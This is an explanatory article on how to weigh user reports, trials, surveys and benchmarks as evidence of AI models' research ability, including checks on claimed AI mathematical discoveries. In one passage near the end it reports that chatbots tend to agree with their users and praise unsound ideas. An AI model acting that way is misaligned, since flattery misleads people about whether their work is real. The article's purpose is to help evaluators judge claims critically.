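# User reports and benchmark scores as evidence of AI research ability

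## What research ability is, and what counts as evidence of it

An AI model's research ability is its skill at producing, choosing, testing and interpreting research ideas. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and now also write code, run it and work through long tasks as "agents" with little human direction. Scientists in many fields use them, but AI research gets the closest attention because a model that is good at it could help build its own successor. The AI developer OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

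Most evidence about research ability comes from user reports or benchmark scores. A user report is someone's informal account of how much a model helped them or what it came up with. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets people compare models. The two often conflict. Some of that conflict is real, but much of it arises because people are talking about different skills or making different claims about the same skill.

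### The parts of research ability

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into coming up with and prioritising ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. For judging a model it helps to cut the work a little differently, so that tasks someone can check in an hour stand apart from tasks that take months to check:

- Carrying out a specified experiment. A researcher hands the model a training script and asks it to try three settings and report which gives the lowest error.
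- Choosing experiments. A training run has become unstable, the budget allows two more runs, and the model has to pick the two that will best distinguish bad data from a bug in the code.
- Generating ideas. The model proposes a new way to detect when a chatbot is flattering its users.
- Judging ideas. The model reads twenty such proposals and picks the one that deserves a month of work, before anyone has tried any of them. Researchers often call this taste; research judgement is a plainer name.
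- Steering a project over weeks. The first results are ambiguous, and the model has to decide whether to carry on, change the question or stop, while keeping track of what it has already ruled out.

One model can be strong at some of these and weak at others. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for its agents, which vary widely even among fairly well-defined jobs. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model for its users.

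The contrast is sharper when the work calls for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that developers train models partly by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can check the answer and hard when the task is to choose a research direction.

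OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These abilities are mostly at the top of the list above. OpenAI adds that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. User reports can also blur the difference between generating ideas and judging them. Someone who says a model had a brilliant idea is describing idea generation, and the user did the judging if the model offered forty ideas and the user picked out the good one.

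### Three claims that people confuse

Someone who praises a model may mean that it can do some task alone, that it makes a person faster, or that it speeds up a whole company or field. These claims are easy to confuse, but none of them implies the others.

A model that can finish half of a researcher's tasks alone may help her very little if she has to redo the work to find out which half, while a model that can't finish any of them may still save her a day by finding a bug. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks. They expect long, ambiguous problems to favour collaboration, and well-defined work that splits into parallel pieces to favour AI alone.

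How much AI speeds up a person differs even more from how much it speeds up a company. In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the developer of the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study's central estimate was that AI capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's staff, however, informally estimated their own uplift, meaning how much more they achieve with AI than without it, at about twelve times.

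Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how both numbers could be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. The argument goes in steps:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it and on how efficient the training methods are. Suppose the two had contributed equally to progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the overall pace can double only if methods improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
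2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computer time for experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight, output is proportional to √(labour × computer time). With computer time fixed, three times the output needs nine times the labour. Cotra's range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the required uplift rises over time. Cotra's guess for today is about ten.

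Cotra calls this very uncertain, and a different weighting of labour against computer time would change the answer a lot. It is much more certain that a company will speed up by less than its researchers do, as long as research also depends on computer time. On METR's estimate, a reader who takes "twelve times" to mean that the company moves twelve times as fast overstates its speedup by a factor of six. OpenAI similarly says that the overall pace of progress probably won't keep up with its own usage figures, because research has many bottlenecks.

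### Kinds of evidence

The table lists seven kinds of evidence, from the least structured to the most.

| Kind of evidence | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator has to infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casual report | What one user remembers and chose to tell | Whether the output was good, and what the user would have managed without it |
| Case report with the output attached | The proof, code or proposal itself | How much the user contributed, and how many failed attempts came first |
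| Survey | What many users believe about their own work | Their actual speed, and the views of people who did not reply |
| Usage records | Hours of agent activity, code changed, experiments started | Whether the activity was worth anything |
| Benchmark | The share of a fixed set of tasks that the model got right | How it would do on other, messier tasks |
| Randomised trial | The difference between work that chance assigned to be done with AI and work done without it | Whether the difference holds for other people, tasks and models |
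| Later outcome | Whether the idea worked, or how fast the company moved | How much of the result was due to the model |

This is not a ranking of trustworthiness, because a case report that includes a complete proof can settle whether the proof is correct, and a survey cannot.

The rows differ most in how they deal with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the model. Someone writing a casual report has to guess it, and people can badly misjudge how fast they work. A randomised trial provides it through a comparison group that does the same kind of work without AI. But Chan and colleagues note that skilled participants are expensive, and that results from trials with different participants are hard to compare over time. Later outcomes again require guessing the counterfactual. Progress at Anthropic may have doubled, but to credit AI for it METR had to set aside other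 causes, such as more computing power, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for doing so.

Chan and colleagues point out that survey respondents may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it later because they have come to expect more. Respondents may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely, since they no longer count them as part of the job.

Usage records do not rely on people's memory, but they mostly count activity. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report of 2026 sorts its measures into inputs (such as agent usage), process, and outputs (such as lines of code changed and experiments). Even output measures can mislead. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's figure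 of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday measures how long agents ran, as Popular AI pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026), and does not show that research became three times as fast.

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases people hear about are not typical. It is easiest to see in user reports, since users post about striking ideas but not dull ones. Benchmarks have a similar problem because their designers need tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task lengths predicted from benchmark scores with those that models managed in company records. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios suggest a large gap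 but don't measure it reliably, because they depend on a chain of conversions between different measures and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone.

A benchmark also needs a ground truth, the standard for scoring answers. This is simple in arithmetic, but for a research idea it may be the result of an experiment or the agreed preference of experts, who can be wrong. The answers must also be new to the model. Contamination occurs when the model's training data includes a test's questions, answers or outcomes, which is like letting a student see the exam beforehand. Chan and colleagues warn that some AI research benchmarks draw on public code, competitions and papers, which makes contamination more likely.

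### One score and three claims

Even a clean benchmark with correct answers may measure something other than what people take it to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Psychologists use "construct" for an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning, and "criterion" for something anyone can check, such as accuracy on the exercises in a particular textbook. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. Transformer's *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* describes a literature review in which about half of the benchmark papers did not clearly define what their benchmarks were meant to measure.

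When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the table of scores included 87% for "graduate-level reasoning". The number came from GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel (2025) imagines how different people might interpret the score. A developer concludes that the model reasons at graduate level, one user hopes it can write a research paper, and another hopes it can help with high school homework.

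The homework claim requires the smallest inference from a GPQA score. School science overlaps with GPQA and is easier, though a pupil needs an explanation and GPQA only requires choosing the right option. The claim about graduate-level reasoning requires a much larger inference, which Reuel does not accept because the questions cover only three sciences and answering a multiple-choice question does not necessarily involve reasoning. The claim about writing a research paper requires an even larger one. Writing a paper involves finding a question, choosing experiments, interpreting the results and keeping the project on course. GPQA tests none of these skills, as it supplies every question and includes the correct answer among the options.

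Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, assessed another set of claims based on GPQA scores and again found that broader claims had weaker support. A high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in GPQA's three sciences. Evidence for the same ability across specialised science should ideally also cover other fields and open-ended questions. A high score gives little support to the claim that a model has general reasoning ability.

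GPQA may still be a good test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper behind that brief, quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A score can be useful even when nobody agrees on what it measures, if it reliably predicts something people care about. So to use GPQA as evidence of research ability, someone would have to show that models with higher scores go on to do better research.

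### Writing the claim down

Before looking at any evidence, the evaluator writes down the exact claim, the model version, the tools the model had, and the decision that depends on the answer. A claim such as "GPT-6.2 Astra is a great researcher", about an OpenAI model that has had a mixed reception, can't be tested.

The version matters because people may be describing different models. The twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported came from internal models, which an outside lab may not be able to use. Tools matter because a model's results can depend on whether the software around it lets it run code, read files or retry after a failure. The decision determines how much error is tolerable. A bad suggestion for a reading list wastes an afternoon, while a bad choice of training run wastes perhaps a month's computing budget.

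Suppose the head of a small AI lab wants to let a model choose which experiments run over the weekend. A usable claim would be that this release of the model picks five runs out of twenty at least as well as the lab's junior researchers, when it has access to the lab's code and past logs but not to the web. Because that claim is about choosing experiments, and about the model working alone, a colleague's story of how fast she now writes code and a GPQA score both have little bearing on it. The lab could learn more by giving the model and the junior researchers twenty proposals from last year, with the results removed from the logs, and comparing their picks with what the experiments found.

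## Checking a user's report of being faster or more productive

Once the claim is written down, the first evidence is often a colleague's report that a model has made her twice as fast. Her figure depends on her guess of how long the work would have taken without the model, and people are bad at guessing this. In the best-known test, experienced programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

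### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. The sixteen participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average.

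Each developer listed real jobs their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that job. If so, the developer could pick any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers had to list the jobs before the coin flip because otherwise someone with AI could have split one job into three and appeared to get more done.

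The study covered 246 jobs, which took two hours on average.

| Who estimated, and when | Effect of AI on the time a job took |
| --- | --- |
| Machine learning experts, forecasting the result | 38% less |
| Economists, forecasting the result | 39% less |
| The developers, before starting | 24% less |
| The developers, after finishing | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so it barely excluded zero. A reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, assumed that AI's effect varies between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, a repeat of the trial could have found a large speedup or a large slowdown, although the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%.

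The 19% figure comes from models that are long out of date, and even in 2025 the researchers warned that AI had little room to help people who knew a big, mature codebase so well. The gap between belief and measurement is less dated, because both cover the same people doing the same tasks. The participants' estimates were off by almost 40 percentage points, and they were wrong after the work as well as before it.

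The measured times also came from the developers, who logged how long they spent on each task, and METR used screen recordings as a check. People who badly misjudged the overall effect of AI could still keep a usable record of their hours, so an evaluator should prefer a log, when one is available, to a user's impression of being faster.

### Why the developers did not notice

The cause isn't known, but the trial offers some good clues. Each developer did each job only once, so no one saw the same bug fixed both with AI and without it. The developers' forecasts tracked the real durations fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without, so they could tell a long job from a short one. They misjudged how much AI changed the time a job took, when they had done each job only one way.

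The screen recordings also show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. It is easy to forget the time spent on cleanup when the code itself appeared in seconds.

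AI may also make work feel easier, which people may mistake for working faster. Some developers in METR's study said that working with AI took less effort, though the researchers couldn't tell whether this contributed to the slowdown. A later set of experiments measured time and effort separately.

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. The tasks were small: adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake, and writing a thank-you note. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window. In the second study, people predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task. When the researchers timed people who were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, the saving was 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

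Nearly all of the error was in people's estimates of how long the tasks would take with AI. They expected to need 99 seconds without AI and needed 94. With AI, they expected to need 43 seconds and needed 86, and just writing the prompt took 49. Reported mental effort did fall, from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale. AI made the tasks easier but not noticeably faster, so anyone who judged speed by how hard the work felt would have overestimated the time saved.

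Using AI did not correct the mistake. In the third study, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, while people who had done the first two alone chose it for 27.7%. Those who had used AI were also less willing to agree that working alone was faster, although it was faster for these easy tasks.

These results don't give a correction factor for research. Every task took less than five minutes, so the time spent typing a prompt mattered much more than it would with an agent that saves someone a day. The kind of mistake people made is still relevant. They predicted their unaided work well but left out much of the work that surrounds the AI's answer.

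### Reports and measurements in other studies

As of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had collected both beliefs about a quantity and measurements of it from the same people. Reviewers therefore have to compare different studies, which is messier.

Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, classified 167 results from studies of AI coding assistants and productivity. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive and 7% were negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measures. The reviewers treat their statistical test of this difference as exploratory because many of the results came from the same papers.

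They also found a flaw in how researchers word their questions. Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement such as "My productivity is improved using the AI tool". Someone who disagrees may mean that the tool made no difference or that it made them less productive, and the answer doesn't show which. This wording may therefore hide some cases where the tool reduced productivity.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) compares self-reported and independently measured productivity gains. They span about 70 percentage points, from METR's measured 19% slowdown to the 50% gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2025. Michels and colleagues attribute the gap to the method of measurement, since both groups used models of similar age. But Anthropic's staff and the maintainers of ten-year-old software in METR's study do different work, so the method can't be the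 whole explanation. The review also lists a field experiment on 4,867 developers at three organisations, which found 26% more tasks completed per week. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI's gains are real on new code and shrink or reverse on mature code. No study has yet tested this directly, but it is a good reason to ask a user whether she was working on new or mature code.

Users' enthusiasm for a tool is even weaker evidence that it makes them more productive. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) surveyed 2,898 engineers who used the assistant GitHub Copilot. Although 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with it, about 60% reported that it saved them less than an hour.

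### How the follow-up trial broke down

Another trial is the obvious remedy for unreliable reports, but by February 2026 METR no longer trusted the data from the one it had started in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones had submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, mostly blame the popularity of AI tools for the problem.

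A growing share of developers would not take part because the study required them to do half of their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more people away.

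A trial can greatly understate the speedup from AI if developers leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has eight jobs that would take two hours each without AI and two that would take 20 hours each. AI shortens the small jobs by 10% and cuts the big ones to two hours each, so the whole list takes about 18 hours instead of 56, a threefold speedup. If she keeps the two big jobs out of the trial, the researchers see 16 hours become 14.4 and report a saving of 10%.

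Jobs had also become harder to time, because some developers would set an agent to work on one and do something unrelated while the agent ran. One developer completed none of the jobs that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

The raw results, though of uncertain value, pointed towards a speedup. With AI, returning developers took 18% less time per job, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR writes time savings as negative numbers, and Michels and colleagues misread the −18% as a slowdown that had barely changed since 2025. The estimate had switched from a slowdown to a speedup.

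METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these figures, since the missing people and tasks were the ones with the most to gain, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, filled in the missing cases with deliberately high values and estimated a speedup of about 20%. It based those values on effects METR had observed, so the estimate could still be too low if the people who stayed away were unlike anyone who took part.

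A randomised trial can normally settle questions that user reports can't, but METR's trial could no longer show whether developers had become faster since early 2025. METR believed they had, based on conversations with participants. When someone cites a trial against a user's report, it is worth checking who refused to take part and which tasks participants withheld.

In November 2026, METR piloted a way around the problem, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Every participant used AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a script for further training a model, so nobody had to give up AI or could choose an easier task. Participants were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Because the study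 compares two models on one task, it doesn't measure how much faster a lab's researchers are than they would be without AI.

### What 349 technical workers reported

METR also tried asking people better questions. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) reports METR's survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers.

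For one question, about speed, respondents estimated how much longer the work would have taken without AI. Three more questions were about value, meaning whatever the respondent, their team or their bosses would find valuable. In one, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. In the third, they estimated the same gain as a fraction of value.

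The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. METR also asked one of the value questions about other dates, and the median answer was 1.3x for March 2025 and a forecast of 2.5x for March 2027.

The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts responded much more often. People who finish a long survey about AI may also be unusually interested in AI. The answers were less consistent than METR had hoped, too. Figures from the question about months should have matched those from the question about fractions, but they did not.

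People who used AI more, or had more experience with it, reported larger gains in value. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR weakly favors the explanation that its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial, which would mean that the other groups' estimates are too high. But the staff may be overcorrecting, or doing work that AI helps with less.

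METR then looked closely at the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two had public output that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated. Two others described things that METR doubted agents could do. One really did seem to have agents doing a lot of productive work, though METR thought this was a gain in quantity more than in value, and the last two gave too little detail to judge. METR still considers averages of around 2x plausible. It also thinks that respondents might have given smaller figures if they had thought for longer, and it advises companies that want to track their own progress to survey managers or productivity researchers ahead of the people doing the work. (Surveys of AI companies' own staff raise further problems, which a later section takes up.)

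### Speed, value and the arithmetic of time

Much of the gap between 3x and 2x could arise even if people remembered accurately, because a person can answer the speed question correctly and still give a number that greatly exaggerates what AI has done for her work.

Take a researcher with a ten-hour day who spends three hours coding and seven on everything else. AI makes her coding three times faster and changes nothing else. Yesterday's work would now take her seven hours plus one, or 80% of the time, so she is 1.25 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share s of someone's time k times faster, then

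speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Even if coding took no time at all, the other seven of her ten hours would remain, so the speedup could not exceed 10/7, or about 1.43x. If this researcher claims to be three times as fast overall, AI must be helping with much more than her code, or she must be counting work she didn't do before.

People do take on new work. Suppose she still codes for three hours a day. She now produces code that would have taken nine hours without AI, so her whole day's work would have taken 7 + 9 = 16 hours instead of 10. If asked how long today's work would have taken without AI, she can truthfully say 1.6 times as long. But without AI she would never have chosen to write that much code.

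METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, shows that the gain in value should lie between these two figures if people spend their time where it is most valuable. The exact gain depends on how useful extra code is without a matching increase in the rest of the research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a standard economic formula called Cobb–Douglas, in which each kind of work has diminishing returns. If coding takes up 30% of the researcher's time, tripling her code multiplies the value of her work by 3^0.3, or about 1.39.

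| What the researcher compares | Calculation | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to do her old work | 10 / (7 + 1) | 1.25x |
| Value of what she produces | 3^0.3 | 1.39x |
| Time her new work would have taken without AI | (7 + 9) / 10 | 1.6x |

The three figures differ more as AI gets faster. In one of METR's examples, AI speeds up half of a person's work fivefold. That person could correctly report a gain of 1.67x on the old work, 2.24x in value or 3x on the new work.

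The speed figure can far exceed the gain in value when people take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Suppose the website takes four hours of a 40-hour week, and the other 36 hours of work go no faster than before. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the week's whole output 156 hours, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast by this measure. But if the website is worth only as much as one hour of ordinary work, the week produced 37 hours' worth of value, compared with 40 in a week without AI.

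METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for something a person does only because it takes little effort with AI. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa also points out that coding with AI can be fun, which undermines the assumption that people spend their time where it is most valuable. Without that assumption, the gain in value can be lower than every figure in the table.

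Counting output can also overstate productivity gains. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote 47% more lines of code per hour that the work was forecast to take, but they took longer to finish. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes a study in which developers with AI wrote much more code but did not release proportionately more software.

### Questions that make a report usable

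A vague report is often worth rescuing, because the user knows things that no survey captures. A few questions usually bring them out:

- Which task was it, and how much of your week does that kind of task take? The answers go straight into the formula above. It also helps to know whether the work was new or part of an old and complicated project.
- What are you comparing it with? The best baseline is a log of a similar job done earlier. A memory of one is weaker, and a guess is weaker still. "Faster than with the last model" is a different claim from "faster than without AI".
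- What did you throw away? Failed attempts and abandoned sessions belong in the total, as does the time it took to realise that they had failed.
- How long did you spend on instructions and checking, and did anyone else have to check? The saving may come out of a colleague's day. Michels and colleagues cite records from the software company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which completed tasks rose by 34% and time spent reviewing code rose by 441%.
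- Was the result as good? Klier (2026), in *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, describes a randomised experiment with 128 knowledge workers at an industrial company. AI made them faster at every task. The quality of their work improved when they were packaging or creating knowledge, but fell when they were acquiring it, which is a large part of research.
- Would you have done this without AI? If not, ask what the result was worth, and ignore how long it would have taken by hand.

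Suppose a researcher says that a model fixed a bug in 25 minutes that would have taken her five hours, a twelvefold speedup. When questioned, she says she also spent 15 minutes writing the instructions, 80 minutes reading and testing the fix, and an hour on a first attempt that she threw away. The total is three hours, so the speedup falls to 1.67x. Bugs like this take up about a tenth of her week, so if the others go equally well, her week as a whole speeds up by about 4%.

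The five-hour figure is now the least reliable number in the report. If the bug would have taken her three hours without AI, it saved her no time. She could get a better estimate by tossing a coin before each of the next twenty such bugs to decide whether to use AI, and logging her time on all of them. This only works if she includes the bugs she would hate to fix by hand.

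## Checking a report that a model made a discovery

A report that a model made a discovery tends to come with something other people can inspect, such as a proof, an algorithm or experimental results, whereas a report that a model made someone faster usually rests on that person's word. If the discovery holds up, it shows that the model can succeed at least once with the help it had. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds, what resources the failed attempts used, or whether the model would have made the discovery without the people who worked with it.

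The evaluator can fill those gaps by asking whether the result is correct, whether it is new, who supplied the key idea, how many attempts failed, and whether the model can repeat the success. Asking in this order saves work, because there is no need to settle who deserves credit for a proof that is wrong. Most of the cases below come from mathematics, where models solved a series of famous open problems in 2026 and where correctness is easiest to establish.

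### Correctness and machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers this a much stricter test than a journal normally applies. But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out that people still have to make sure that statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove.

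The Navier–Stokes problem shows why the exact statement matters. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI proved that it can, and published a Lean version of the proof. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a flow in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's wording allows such a force, but many experts think of the problem without one, according to Scientific American, and some might call the solution a loophole.

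The proof is correct either way, but it covers only fluids acted on by an outside force. In November, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that fluids with no outside force can blow up too.

A proof can also be correct before anyone understands it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs from that month by how well people had digested them. The Euler proof, about fluids without friction, had a readable write-up. The Navier–Stokes paper was technically readable but needed more work. The proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for prime numbers, existed only as an enormous Lean file. An evaluator can accept all three as correct, but until experts have digested a proof, it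 is hard to tell whether its main idea came from an older paper.

### Claims that no machine can check

Most AI research has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Suppose a model proposes a training method and reports that the method makes chatbots flatter users less. Rerunning the code can confirm the numbers, but it can't show that the test measures flattery, that the researchers tuned the older method as carefully as the new one, or that the effect would survive in a larger model. People have to judge these things, and they often disagree.

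Not having a quick way to check a discovery is most dangerous for someone working alone with a chatbot. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, addresses the growing number of people who wrongly believed they had made an important discovery this way. According to the post, many more people had been fooled than had made real breakthroughs, so even someone who feels confident should run some sanity checks.

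People can be fooled because a chatbot knows a lot of science and tends to agree with its user, who already hopes the idea is right. Its praise is weak evidence because it might well have praised a bad idea just as warmly. Some users think the warning doesn't apply to them because they believe the idea was theirs and the chatbot only helped organise it. But the warning still applies if nobody else has checked the idea.

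An easy first test is to give the idea to a different model in a fresh conversation, present it as a stranger's work and ask for the most serious flaw. The user should then turn the idea into a numerical prediction that could fail, and read the most closely related papers. Experts often don't reply to messages about such ideas because they receive so many, so their silence doesn't show whether the idea is good.

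The post predates the discoveries of 2026, and an expert using a current model is much more likely to find something real. But the experts in this section could check the model's output themselves or have Lean check it. A user who can do neither is in much the same position as in 2025.

### Whether the result is new

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025, these labels led to the best-known false report of an AI discovery.

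eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the order of events. The mathematician Mark Sellke credited OpenAI's GPT-5 with ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and with partial advances on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades. Bloom replied that this was a dramatic misrepresentation, because GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. On his site, as The Decoder reported, "open" only meant that he personally did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

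The claim of discovery would be false even if every solution were correct. People introduced the error when they changed "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had scraped answers off the internet and passed them off as its own. That criticism goes too far, since by Bloom's account GPT-5 had found references. Finding an obscure paper that solves a problem, when the list's maintainer has missed it, is a useful research skill, but it isn't the one Weil announced.

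The episode is also weak evidence of what later models can do. An unreleased OpenAI model made a real discovery, a disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI published in May 2026 and recalls in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

To check novelty, an evaluator can ask a specialist and run a separate literature search, perhaps with another model, since models are good at this. The search should cover the method as well as the result, and it should use several names for each, because different fields often have different words for the same thing. (A model may also reproduce a solution from its training data without knowing where it came from, a problem that a later section covers.)

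### Who supplied the key idea

A result can be new even if its main idea was already known. The *Ten advances* of August 2026 came with machine-checked proofs, and OpenAI said in its announcement that there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Howlett, in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, reports that two of the most exciting results used other people's recent ideas without properly citing them.

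One result was a better estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in very high-dimensional spaces. Its proof depended on an argument that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and Miller accused OpenAI of misconduct. The other result settled a question in group theory by combining ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote both papers, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI corrected its announcement. The evidence supports the claim that the model is very good at combining known ideas, which is very useful in research, but it doesn't show that the model came up with those ideas.

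Researchers can settle much of this by saying in their paper what the model did. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists already had an algorithm whose running time grew almost in proportion to the size of the network, and another whose running time was fully proportional but which relied on random choices. For decades they had looked for a fully proportional algorithm that needed no randomness.

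According to the statement that Aaronson quotes, the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three authors then verified, simplified and clarified the proof. Their statement is unusually good evidence of where the key idea came from, because they were there, know the field well enough to recognise an idea, and gave away credit they could have kept.

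User reports can overstate or hide a model's share of the work, depending on what the user stands to gain. In *Theoretical Physics Slop*, Peter Woit discusses a physics paper by Stephen Hsu, who credited an AI model. Woit points out that Hsu is also an AI entrepreneur with a reason to promote the story that AI can do theoretical physics. Woit expects other physicists to use models in the same way without saying so.

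The people involved in the Navier–Stokes case disagree, but they all trace the general strategy to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who build a flow out of infinitely many layers, each more finely detailed than the last. They had reached blowup only with an outside force that was not smooth, and the official problem requires a smooth one. By late August, Alpöge and Buckmaster had reached blowup with a smooth force for several related equations, in work that Tao (2026) described as containing significant AI input. They announced it on September 7, and the next day OpenAI announced its solution for Navier–Stokes itself.

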